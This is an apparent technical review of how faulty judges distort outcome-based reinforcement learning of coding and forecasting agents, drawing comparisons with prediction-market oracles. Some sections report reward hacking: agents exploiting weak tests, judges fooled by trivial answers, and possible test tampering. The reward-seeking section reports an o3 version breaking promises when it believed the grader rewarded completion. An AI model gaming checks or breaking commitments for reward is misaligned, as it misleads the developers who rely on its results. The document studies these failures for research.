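# Unreliable judges in the outcome-based training of AI agents, and what blockchain dispute systems suggest

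## What is an agent trained on outcomes rewarded for?

Outcome-based training rewards an AI agent for its results. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools such as a web search or a command line. The agent attempts the task without being shown how to do it, a judge checks the result, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more common. The method became established in mathematics and programming, where a program can do the checking, and researchers have since extended it to tasks such as forecasting world events.

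The judge can be wrong, so three things need separate names. The *event* is what actually happened, such as a program working or failing, or a minister resigning or staying. The *ruling* is the judge's official answer about the event, and the judge may be a program, another AI model, a person, a panel or a vote. The *reward* is a number that the training software computes from the ruling. The event affects the agent's training only through the ruling, so the agent is rewarded for the rulings it gets, and for good work only as far as those rulings match the events.

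### The training loop

The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round into four steps. The agent makes several independent attempts at the same task. The judge scores each attempt, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The training software compares each score with the group's average. Then it adjusts the model so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

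The common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". It gives attempt *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, the weight

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

An agent's attempt may include many commands and tool calls, all of which get the same weight. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a hard question on which a model produces 31 wrong solutions and one right one. The formula gives the right solution a weight of about +5.6 and each wrong one about −0.18, so the model moves strongly toward the reasoning behind the single success. If that solution were also wrong and the judge passed it by mistake, the weights would be the same. More generally, GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts,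 including false positives, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges. If the judge gives all 32 attempts the same ruling, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### A coding agent and a forecasting agent

A coding agent gets a report of a software fault and has to change the code to fix it. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of such tasks, takes them from open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent sees the report and the code but not the tests. Its change passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do. SWE-bench began as a benchmark, but developers also train on tasks of this kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on about 280 such tasks, with a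 reward of 1 if the test suite passed and 0 otherwise. Here the event is that the change repairs the fault, and the ruling is that the tests passed.

The forecasting agent is a little more involved. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market. For each question they drew a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and had it state a probability *p*. The reward was

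*R* = −(*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the question resolved "yes" and 0 if it resolved "no". Under this rule a forecaster expects the most reward by stating its honest probability. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 after a "yes" and 0.64 after a "no". But *y* is Polymarket's ruling. If the event took place and the market nevertheless resolved "no", the agent pays 0.64 for a forecast that deserved a penalty of 0.04, and over many such cases it learns to predict rulings.

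Even with a perfect judge, luck can reward the worse forecast. Levy points out that a forecaster who gives a die a one-in-six chance of showing a six is exactly right, but is rewarded less than one who said "certain" whenever a six comes up. This randomness comes from the event itself and averages out over many questions, unlike bias in the judge's rulings.

### Prediction markets and oracles

A prediction market sells contracts whose payout depends on a future event. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) sets out the standard design, in which a contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event more likely than the price implies has a reason to buy, so people read a price of 30 cents as a probability of about 30%. Somebody then has to establish what happened. Kalshi, a regulated American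 exchange, employs staff who check the outcome against sources named in advance. Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and its contracts are programs that pay out automatically. Since every computer on the network must be able to repeat and verify each calculation, such a program cannot look up the news itself. It needs an *oracle*, a procedure that supplies a blockchain contract with facts about the outside world. Polymarket's oracle is called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, anyone may dispute the answer during a challenge window, and if nobody does, it stands. A dispute goes to a vote among the holders of UMA's digital token. By Kota's figures, about 1.5% of proposals end in dispute. That is a small share of a large number, since *Whether Is Not When* (2026) counts 2.37 million Polymarket markets, with 1.24 billion trades,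 between November 2022 and September 2026.

Market contracts and training rewards both depend on a ruling about an event, not on the event itself. The holder of a "yes" contract collects when the oracle rules "yes", whatever happened, and *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Polymarket's resolutions can differ from the actual event. The same errors can reach the forecasting agent of Turtel and colleagues, because the oracle's ruling is also its training signal. A wrong ruling in a market takes money from people who can notice and object, so blockchain markets have had to build procedures for contesting rulings. In training, a wrong ruling changes the model, but there is usually no losing party to complain, and the training loop described above has no such procedure.

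### How to state a judge's error

Two rates describe a judge who answers yes or no. The false positive rate, ρ+, is the share of incorrect work that the judge rules correct. The false negative rate, ρ−, is the share of correct work that the judge rules incorrect. For forecasting questions, read "no" and "yes" for "incorrect" and "correct". A single number combines them:

*J* = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

*J*, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the judge's chance of approving correct work minus its chance of approving incorrect work. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1. At 0 the rulings carry no information, and below 0 the judge is more likely to approve incorrect work than correct work. A judge that approves everything never rejects good work, but its false positive rate, ρ+, is 1, so its *J* is 0, the same as a coin flip's. Gupta and Joshi report figures for two real judges on a set of mathematics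 problems. A rule-based answer checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, for a *J* of about 0.90. An AI model had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a *J* of about 0.50. The sign of *J* largely determines whether random errors slow learning or reverse it.

Many published error figures measure something other than ρ+, the share of wrong work that gets approved. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that human engineers had checked. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 code changes that passed the original tests, and 19.78% of these failed the stricter ones. That figure is the share of approved work that was wrong, which can differ greatly from ρ+. For example, if tests pass every right change and half of all wrong ones, ρ+ is 50%. With those tests, about 5% of approved changes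 are wrong when the agent is right nine times in ten, and about 82% are wrong when it is right one time in ten.

### Five ways a ruling can be unfaithful

The cause of a judge's errors matters at least as much as their rates. Some errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the work is correct, and not on the task or anything else about what the agent produced. The paper's standard model is a judge whose ruling flips with a fixed probability. A test that occasionally fails for reasons unrelated to the code comes close to this. The agent can do nothing to attract or avoid such errors, so their rate stays the same throughout training.

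An *exploitable error* is a false positive that the agent can learn to bring about. Yu and colleagues found a clear candidate in Django, a web framework. The task was to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text, so a correct solution first converts the password to text. The tests tried only passwords that were already text, and twenty-five changes without the conversion passed. An AI judge can be even easier to satisfy. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon. An agent with a command line may also be able to tamper with the judge itself, so *What Broke & Why* recommends filtering the agent's commands, partly to keep it from sabotaging the tests. A forecasting agent that only states probabilities has no such way to influence the judgment, but one that could also trade, or publish the evidence that a judge reads, might.

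Some repeatable errors cannot be exploited. OpenAI describes a task whose tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description doesn't mention. Correct solutions that don't use that name fail. The agent cannot use this error to earn undeserved reward, though it may learn to work around it.

The judge may also have an interest in the result. UMA's voters lose part of their stake if they vote "incorrectly", and the majority decides what was incorrect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, observes that a rational voter therefore tries to agree with the majority and considers the truth only as a guide to what others will probably pick. The survey found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes. A large holder who had also bet on the question would gain twice from a false ruling. A test suite has no such interest, but a similar problem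 arises in training when a model's own most frequent answer serves as the answer key, because the model is then both party and judge. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

Sometimes a ruling has no agreed answer to match. In June 2026 a $345 million Polymarket contract on a peace deal with Iran stalled because it required a "permanent" peace and the parties had reached an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Coding tasks have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model often failed. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for functions that the description did not ask for. For example, one problem's tests covered three faults, but its description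 mentioned only one. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the reviewed problems were chosen for being hard to pass. ρ+ and ρ− have no meaning for a truly ambiguous question, because there is no fact to compare the ruling with.

Finally, the ruling may come late or never. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) collected 3,323 disputed UMA cases. Voters ruled 53.93% of them "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the contract's terms allowed one. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert check 100 machine-written forecasting questions. The expert found three that nobody could resolve because the required data did not exist. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. Their AI judge identified one of the three as unresolvable and ruled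 yes or no on the other two.

Leaving unresolved questions out of the training data can also bias it toward "yes" answers. "Will it happen by December?" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline, so a collection made in the summer contains too many yeses. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this in their test set by including only questions whose scheduled close had passed. Levy avoided waiting for questions to resolve by rewarding the model for matching the current market price. This replaces the ruling with the opinion of traders, who are betting on a future ruling.

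### Two routes from a wrong ruling to a worse agent

A judge's mistakes can shape an agent's behavior even if the agent doesn't know what the judge checks or that a judge exists. In the Django task, a model that omits the conversion gets the same score as one that includes it, so training does not favor including it. If code without the conversion is also shorter or passes the other tests more easily, training will make the omission more common.

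In the other route, a capable model may form a belief about what the judge rewards and choose its actions accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the judge rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leadership that preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from before its safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after the second. For an earlier version,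 the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate before it had seen any documents was already close to 87%, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

A model's belief about what is rewarded can also be false. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience to every instruction, even dangerous ones. The harm then comes from the model expecting a ruling that no judge would have made. Better rulings are therefore only a partial remedy. They stop training from mistakenly reinforcing bad work, but a reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates an accurate judge still collects the full reward. Training has nothing to penalise until the model encounters a case where it believes the judge is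 absent or wrong.

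## What beliefs does a forecasting agent learn when rulings can be wrong?

A forecasting agent that only states probabilities cannot cause wrong rulings, but wrong rulings still affect what it learns. It learns to predict rulings, and the probability that a judge rules "yes" can differ from the probability that the event happens. The size of the difference depends on the judge's error rates.

### The best report under the Brier score

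Turtel and colleagues rewarded their Polymarket forecaster with the negative of its Brier score. The Brier score is the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. From here on, *p* is the probability of the event, *r* is the agent's report, and *q* is the probability that the judge rules "yes".

A "yes" ruling can come about in two ways. Either the event happens and the judge recognises it, which has probability (1 − ρ−)*p*, or the event does not happen and the judge rules "yes" by mistake, which has probability ρ+(1 − *p*). Together,

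*q* = (1 − ρ−)*p* + ρ+(1 − *p*) = ρ+ + *J*·*p*.

The report costs the agent (1 − *r*)² after a "yes" and *r*² after a "no". Its expected cost is therefore

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The agent cannot affect the second term. The first is zero when *r* = *q*, so the best report is ρ+ + *J*·*p*, the probability of the ruling. The same report is best under the logarithmic score, another common reward for forecasters.

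Suppose an event has a 90% probability, and the judge has a ρ+ of 5% and a ρ− of 10%. Then *J* is 0.85 and the best report is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.815. An agent that reports the true probability, 0.90, loses an extra (0.90 − 0.815)², or about 0.0072, per question on average, so training moves it toward 0.815. The table shows the same judge's effect on other events.

| Probability of the event | Best report | Average cost of reporting the event's probability |
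|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.0012 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.0006 |
| 0.90 | 0.815 | 0.0072 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.0100 |

The judge's errors keep all forecasts between 0.05 and 0.90. The agent learns to give uncertain forecasts even when the outcome is certain, and the distortion is largest for the events it could predict best.

### Recovering the event's probability

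Rulings alone do not show how large this distortion is. Suppose the judge rules "yes" on 81.5% of thousands of similar questions. Three explanations fit equally well: an event probability of 0.90 with the judge described above, 0.815 with a perfect judge, or 0.75 with a judge who never misses an event but rules "yes" on 26% of non-events. More rulings would measure the 81.5% more precisely without favouring any of these explanations, because that single figure depends on three unknowns, the event probability and the judge's two error rates.

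An audit can supply the other two. Someone draws a random sample of questions, establishes carefully what happened, and compares the answers with the rulings. The share of non-events that the judge ruled "yes" estimates ρ+, and the share of events that it ruled "no" estimates ρ−. Rearranging the formula for *q* then gives

*p* = (*q* − ρ+) / *J*,

which in the example is (0.815 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.90. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive both formulas and point out the exception: when *J* is 0, rulings are independent of events and there is nothing to recover. A low *J* also magnifies mistakes. At 0.5, an error of one point in *q* becomes two points in *p*. The audit has to be accurate too, since putting ρ− at 5% instead of 10% would turn the recovered 0.90 into 0.85.

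A developer who knows the error rates can also correct the reward, so that the agent's best report is *p* itself. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to do this for any score that rewards honest forecasts. For the Brier score, the corrected penalty is

- after a "yes" ruling: [(1 − ρ+)(1 − *r*)² − ρ−*r*²] / *J*
- after a "no" ruling: [(1 − ρ−)*r*² − ρ+(1 − *r*)²] / *J*

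In the example, a report of 0.90 has a penalty of about −0.084 (a bonus) after a "yes" ruling and 0.857 after a "no". The average penalty is 0.09, the same as the honest forecaster's under a perfect judge.

Some methods work without the audit, but they need other assumptions. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies surrogate scoring to forecasts of whether scientific findings will replicate, where only a small fraction of the studies can be repeated. Surrogate scoring uses all participants' forecasts to estimate a stand-in for the truth and the stand-in's error rates. Liu and Chen's version assumes that participants err independently given the event's outcome. That assumption fails if they all trust the same misleading newspaper, and the method will then treat their agreement as accuracy.

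### A judge with habits

So far the error rates have been the same for every question, which is seldom realistic. The formula of Menon and colleagues also works when each question has its own ρ+ and ρ−. But recovering *p* then requires the error rates for that kind of question, and an overall average is not enough.

A judge might settle questions about a war from the official statements of one army, which announces advances early and admits losses late or never. ρ+ and ρ− might then be 30% and 2% for questions about the army's advances, and 1% and 40% for questions about its losses. If both kinds of event happen half the time, the agent learns to report 0.64 for advances and about 0.31 for losses. The agent can even rank the two kinds of event in the wrong order. If advances succeed 40% of the time and losses occur 70% of the time, its best reports are 0.57 for advances and 0.42 for losses.

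The agent has learned the judge's habits as if they were features of the world, because the training data doesn't show that these numbers are facts about press statements rather than about the war. The agent's written reasoning might attribute them to the army's equipment or morale, and it would receive the same reward.

Wrong rulings distort yes-or-no predictions less than they distort probabilities. Menon and colleagues prove that if ρ+ and ρ− are equal on each question and below one half, a "yes" ruling is more likely than not exactly when the event itself is more likely than not. This holds only for the 50% threshold. Suppose a judge errs 10% of the time in both directions. Someone who wants to act when an event is at least 90% likely should then act at a reported 82%, but cannot work that out without knowing the error rate. The guarantee does not apply to the war example, because the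 two rates there are unequal.

Bosse and colleagues found that AI judges built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro accepted search snippets at face value and tended to treat missing news as evidence that nothing had happened. Inferring this from missing news is reasonable for an American attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported. It failed for a question on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because answering that requires searching a database. A forecaster trained on such rulings would learn to underestimate how often obscure official acts occur.

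This would be hard to notice, because Bosse and colleagues also report a real pattern that justifies low forecasts. When a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will carry out the plan within three months almost always resolve "no", because such institutions are slow. A low forecast on such a question could reflect this slowness, the judge's failure to find the institutions' announcements, or both.

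### Market prices are forecasts of rulings

The same reasoning applies to prediction markets, where the ruling decides what traders collect. *Whether Is Not When* gives the usual conditions for reading a price as a probability: traders are neutral about risk and value money later as much as money now. The ruling must also match the event.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) studies the second condition. In its model, the price is the expected payout times a discount for having money locked up until the oracle settles. Its example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where the "no" side traded at around $0.96 for months. Few traders can have believed there was a 4% chance of this happening, but a buyer had to wait most of a year to earn about 4.2%.

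Some contracts can also end in a split, which pays each side 50 cents. For the event with a 90% probability and the judge from the table, a 5% chance of a split makes the expected payout of a "yes" contract 0.95 × 0.815 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 80 cents. If traders want a 2% discount for the wait, the price is about 78 cents. An observer who reads this as a 78% probability is 12 points too low, even though no trader has made a mistake. To recover the 90% figure, the observer has to estimate the discount, the chance of a split and the oracle's error rates.

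Separating these components from prices is as hard as separating *p* from the judge's errors. A price of 96 cents may reflect doubt, delay or both. Gebele and Matthes looked at contracts that stayed above 90 cents for at least seven consecutive days, and treated the highest prices at each time to settlement as nearly free of doubt. Near-certain contracts tend to have lower prices the further they are from settlement, and adjusting for the discount estimated from these highest prices removed 48–88% of that pattern. The discount includes any remaining oracle risk, so it does not isolate the effect of wrong rulings. They also excluded markets whose prices later reversed sharply, which probably removed some surprising rulings.

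*Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that when a few large token holders can sway an oracle, a price may predict the ruling correctly and still be systematically wrong about the event. A market's rules can also make the ruling differ from the event. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* notes that organisers declared two winners of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, but Polymarket's contract allowed only one player to resolve "yes". Trading also tends to continue once a ruling is in doubt, when traders are betting largely on the vote. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, under 1% of those that UMA settled, and 2,347 of them still had trades within 24 hours of the dispute.

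The gap is probably small for clear-cut events. *Whether Is Not When* dated 208 geopolitical events by the first web report that met the contract's terms, and these dates reproduced 98% of Polymarket's rulings on the related markets. This figure is not an estimate of the oracle's accuracy, because the researchers chose events that a single report could settle and dropped those whose dates conflicted with the market.

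### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Developers have now trained several forecasting agents on rulings of this kind. Turtel and colleagues trained their 2025 model, which has 14 billion parameters, on the 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 machine-written ones. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the combined forecasts from seven runs of the model had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

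Turtel and colleagues trained this model with ReMax, which, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation. That division shrinks the rare large penalties that should make a forecaster cautious. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. With a modified GRPO that leaves out the division, 7.9% did, and a model trained that way scored 0.192, almost as well as the ReMax model. The best report in the table is therefore only the one that the reward encourages, and the training algorithm can pull forecasts away from it even when every ruling is right.

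Later projects replaced the market's rulings with automated ones. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 training questions from news articles and had a fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rule on them from later news. Gemini discarded questions it could not settle with high confidence. Training on these rulings improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 new questions from the same pipeline, and from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

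In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting agents on events that had not yet happened. Each evening, the agent searched the web and made forecasts on 500 questions due to resolve the next day, and the system stored its work. A day later, a separate program for each source looked up the outcomes, and the system computed the rewards. Three small open models improved over eight days of this training.

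On average, though, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, and Han and colleagues dropped them. This is harmless if outcomes go missing at random, but it can bias the agent if one answer is harder to confirm than the other. Suppose half of all events happen, and the programs find the outcome for 80% of the events that happen and 50% of those that don't. This would leave out 35% of the questions, and 62% of the remaining ones would have the answer "yes". An agent trained on them would report 0.62 for events with a probability of 0.50, even if every ruling were correct. Han and colleagues do not report whether outcomes were missing more often for one answer than the other.

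*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also learned to search the web, but on 2,113 Polymarket questions that had already resolved. Filters hid anything published after the forecast date. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better). Both did slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, while the market price scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those priced between 10 and 90 cents. Training mainly improved calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Afifi and colleagues describe Polymarket's outcomes as "verified", so their model is also calibrated to the platform's rulings.

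None of these studies measured how wrong rulings affected the trained model. Measuring this would require training two copies of a forecaster, one on audited rulings and the other on unaudited ones, and testing both on audited questions.

### An audit of an automated resolver

Bosse and colleagues measured how often an automated judge errs, although they built theirs to evaluate forecasters, not to train them. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents researched each of 1,499 questions on the web. They disagreed on 131, and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 decided those. An expert checked a random 100 of the rulings and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and the other two rulings were on questions that could not be resolved. From this they estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

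This is a respectable result, but it provides too little data to correct a forecaster. Only two of the four errors concern ρ+ and ρ−. About 29% of the full set resolved "yes", so the sample probably contained around 29 events and 68 non-events. That suggests a ρ− of 3.4% and a ρ+ of 1.5%. But with only one error among 29 events, the true ρ− could plausibly lie between about 1% and 17%. Estimating a ρ− of 10% to within three points would require about 380 events, or roughly 1,300 audited questions. The expert needed 13 minutes per question, so that audit would take about 280 hours.

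The error rate may also be higher elsewhere. The 1,499 questions remained from 14,073 after a strict filter kept only those that another AI agent had rated "very certainly" resolvable. *Future-as-Label* used a single, older model instead of a panel, and reports no comparable audit.

The panel's three votes are also not independent opinions. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third, differently instructed agent on 100 or more. If copies of a model all make the same mistake, there is no dissenting vote and no tie-break.

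### Do small error rates wash out?

An error rate of a few per cent can matter even over thousands of questions if the errors are predictable from the question. *Future-as-Label* argues that the judge's errors only add noise, because the judge never sees the model's forecasts. This does prevent the agent from causing errors in its favour, but it doesn't make the errors random. The paper itself lists possible bias in automated resolution among its limitations.

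"Noise" here can mean randomness in events or errors in rulings. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) name noisy outcomes as a main difficulty in training forecasters, meaning the randomness of the events themselves. This randomness averages out, but slowly. Levy simulated it by turning the answers to arithmetic problems into probabilities and rewarding the model based on random draws from those probabilities. Two runs differed only in the draws, yet one gave results closer to those of training on the true answers and the other to those of training with no useful answers.

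Misrulings cause an error that does not average out over more questions. In the first example, chance typically moves the observed share of "yes" rulings by about 4 points over 100 similar questions and by 0.4 points over 10,000. The gap between 0.90 and 0.815 stays at 8.5 points, so the agent becomes more confident in the wrong number as data accumulates.

Experiments on mathematics and other reasoning tasks disagree about how much wrong answer keys harm training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that with up to 30% of answer keys wrong, most models did nearly as well as with correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error, and measurable losses at 20–30%. Even the first result may not carry over to forecasting. A wrong answer key can reinforce an attempt only if the model produces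 that same wrong answer, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out, and most wrong answers to a mathematics problem never come up. Yes-or-no forecasts lack this protection, because whichever attempt is closest to the wrong ruling gets the highest reward.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to direct evidence from forecasting. The researchers generated questions and answers from news articles and had a second model check them. It rejected 60%, most often because the article did not clearly support the answer. A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions forecast better than one trained on 30,000 questions filtered only to remove hints that gave away the answer. Bad answers probably account for part of the difference. But the experiment does not isolate their effect, because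 the filters also selected for relevance and type of answer, and the smaller set came from a single news source.

The reply is largely right for ordinary forecasts. With the error rates suggested by the audit, the best report is 0.49 for an event with a probability of 0.50, and 0.87 for one with a probability of 0.90. Current forecasters make larger mistakes than that for other reasons. But the distortion is proportionally much larger for rare events. If the judge's false positive rate, ρ+, is 1.5%, the best report for a one-in-a-thousand event is about 1.6%, which is sixteen times too high, and the best report for a one-in-ten-thousand event is nearly the same. The agent's forecasts of unlikely disasters would therefore mostly reflect the judge's false positive rate.

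A low average error rate can also hide clusters of errors. Suppose that a tenth of the questions concern obscure official acts, that 60% of these acts happen, and that the judge misses half of those that do. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is 3%, lower than the estimate of Bosse and colleagues. But the agent learns to give these acts a 30% probability, when 60% of them happen. Sending doubtful questions to people would help only if the judge's misses looked doubtful, and these don't, because the judge finds no news of the act and rules that it didn't happen.

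A test set with rulings from the same judge would not reveal the problem, because a report of 0.30 scores better on it than the correct 0.60. Rulings from another judge are a better check. In *Future-as-Label*, the model improved more on Metaculus questions, which have a different judge, than on questions from the paper's own pipeline. This suggests that most of what the model learned was not specific to its judge. The comparison cannot detect errors that the two judges share, such as overlooking events that no newspaper covered.

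## When do wrong rulings only slow learning, and when do they reverse it?

A coding agent, unlike a forecaster that only states probabilities, can influence the rulings because the judge rules on the agent's work. Random errors in the rulings mostly slow the agent's learning. The serious damage comes from errors the agent can exploit.

### Why the sign of J sets the direction

Rad and colleagues work out what GRPO does on average when every wrong attempt has the same chance of approval. Suppose a share *c* of the agent's attempts at a task are correct. The average reward is 1 − ρ− for a correct attempt and ρ+ for a wrong one, so the average over all attempts is *q* = ρ+ + *J*·*c*. This is the forecaster's formula with *c* in place of the event's probability. Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

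In a large group, the average and standard deviation in GRPO's formula are close to *q* and σ, which gives the following average weights:

- correct attempt: (1 − ρ− − *q*) / σ = *J*(1 − *c*) / σ
- wrong attempt: (ρ+ − *q*) / σ = −*J*·*c* / σ

The gap between them is *J*/σ. Since σ is positive, the sign of *J* alone determines which kind of attempt training favours. If *J* is positive, correct attempts become more common and the agent learns. If *J* is zero, both average weights are zero and the agent drifts at random. If *J* is negative, wrong attempts become more common and the agent unlearns what it knew.

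If a judge has a ρ− of 0.1 and a ρ+ of 0.2, *J* is 0.7. When half the attempts are correct, *q* is 0.55 and σ is about 0.50, so correct attempts get an average weight of +0.70 and wrong ones −0.70. With a perfect judge, the weights would be +1 and −1, so at this point the agent learns about 70% as fast. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast the agent learns but not where it ends up.

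That conclusion assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Many developers add such a penalty to keep the model from changing too much. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller *J* shifts that balance toward the original model, which lowers final accuracy however long training lasts.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family on 10,239 Python tasks. They randomly reversed test results at chosen rates and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation tasks.

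| *J* | ρ+ | ρ− | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

A *J* only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy judges would eventually have produced the same accuracy as the perfect one.

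At a *J* of 0.3, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do, because they make the gap *J*/σ in the formula smaller. At the starting accuracy, a judge that makes only false negatives approves very few attempts, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. For a judge that makes only false positives, σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. The real difference is smaller because the experiment used groups of eight, and with only false negatives, most groups contain no approved attempt, so the agent learns nothing from them. Allowing for this, the agent still learns about 25% faster from the judge with only false negatives. By the same calculation, the order reverses once the agent is usually right, so false positives are the more harmful random error mainly on hard tasks.

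Lv, Xie and colleagues found even more tolerance of wrong rewards in mathematics (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed the reward of every attempt, which makes *J* 0.2. The model's best score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, was 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct and about 5% before training. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, which makes *J* zero, training failed.

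The effect of errors depends on whether they hit whole groups or single attempts. Reversing every result in a group reverses every weight in it. If this happens to a fraction *f* of groups, the average weight is (1 − *f*) − *f* = 1 − 2*f* times the correct one, which is again *J*. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and scored it by the share of tests its programs passed. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's late scores stayed within one point of the clean run's 0.890, although the 95% interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. With 30% reversed, it lost about two points.

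At the same error rate, reversing rulings on single attempts did more harm than reversing whole groups. At 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for the clean run. One likely reason is that single reversals change the weights in groups whose eight attempts are all correct. Reversing all eight rulings leaves them unanimous, so every weight is still zero, whereas reversing one gives that correct attempt a weight of −2.65. These errors in the weights cancel out over many groups, but they make training more erratic.

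Other results fit the theory less well. Gupta and Joshi point out that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when only 30% of questions were reversed. That gives a *J* of 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. They also report that random errors in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the original model, but lacked a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about six points in a short test.

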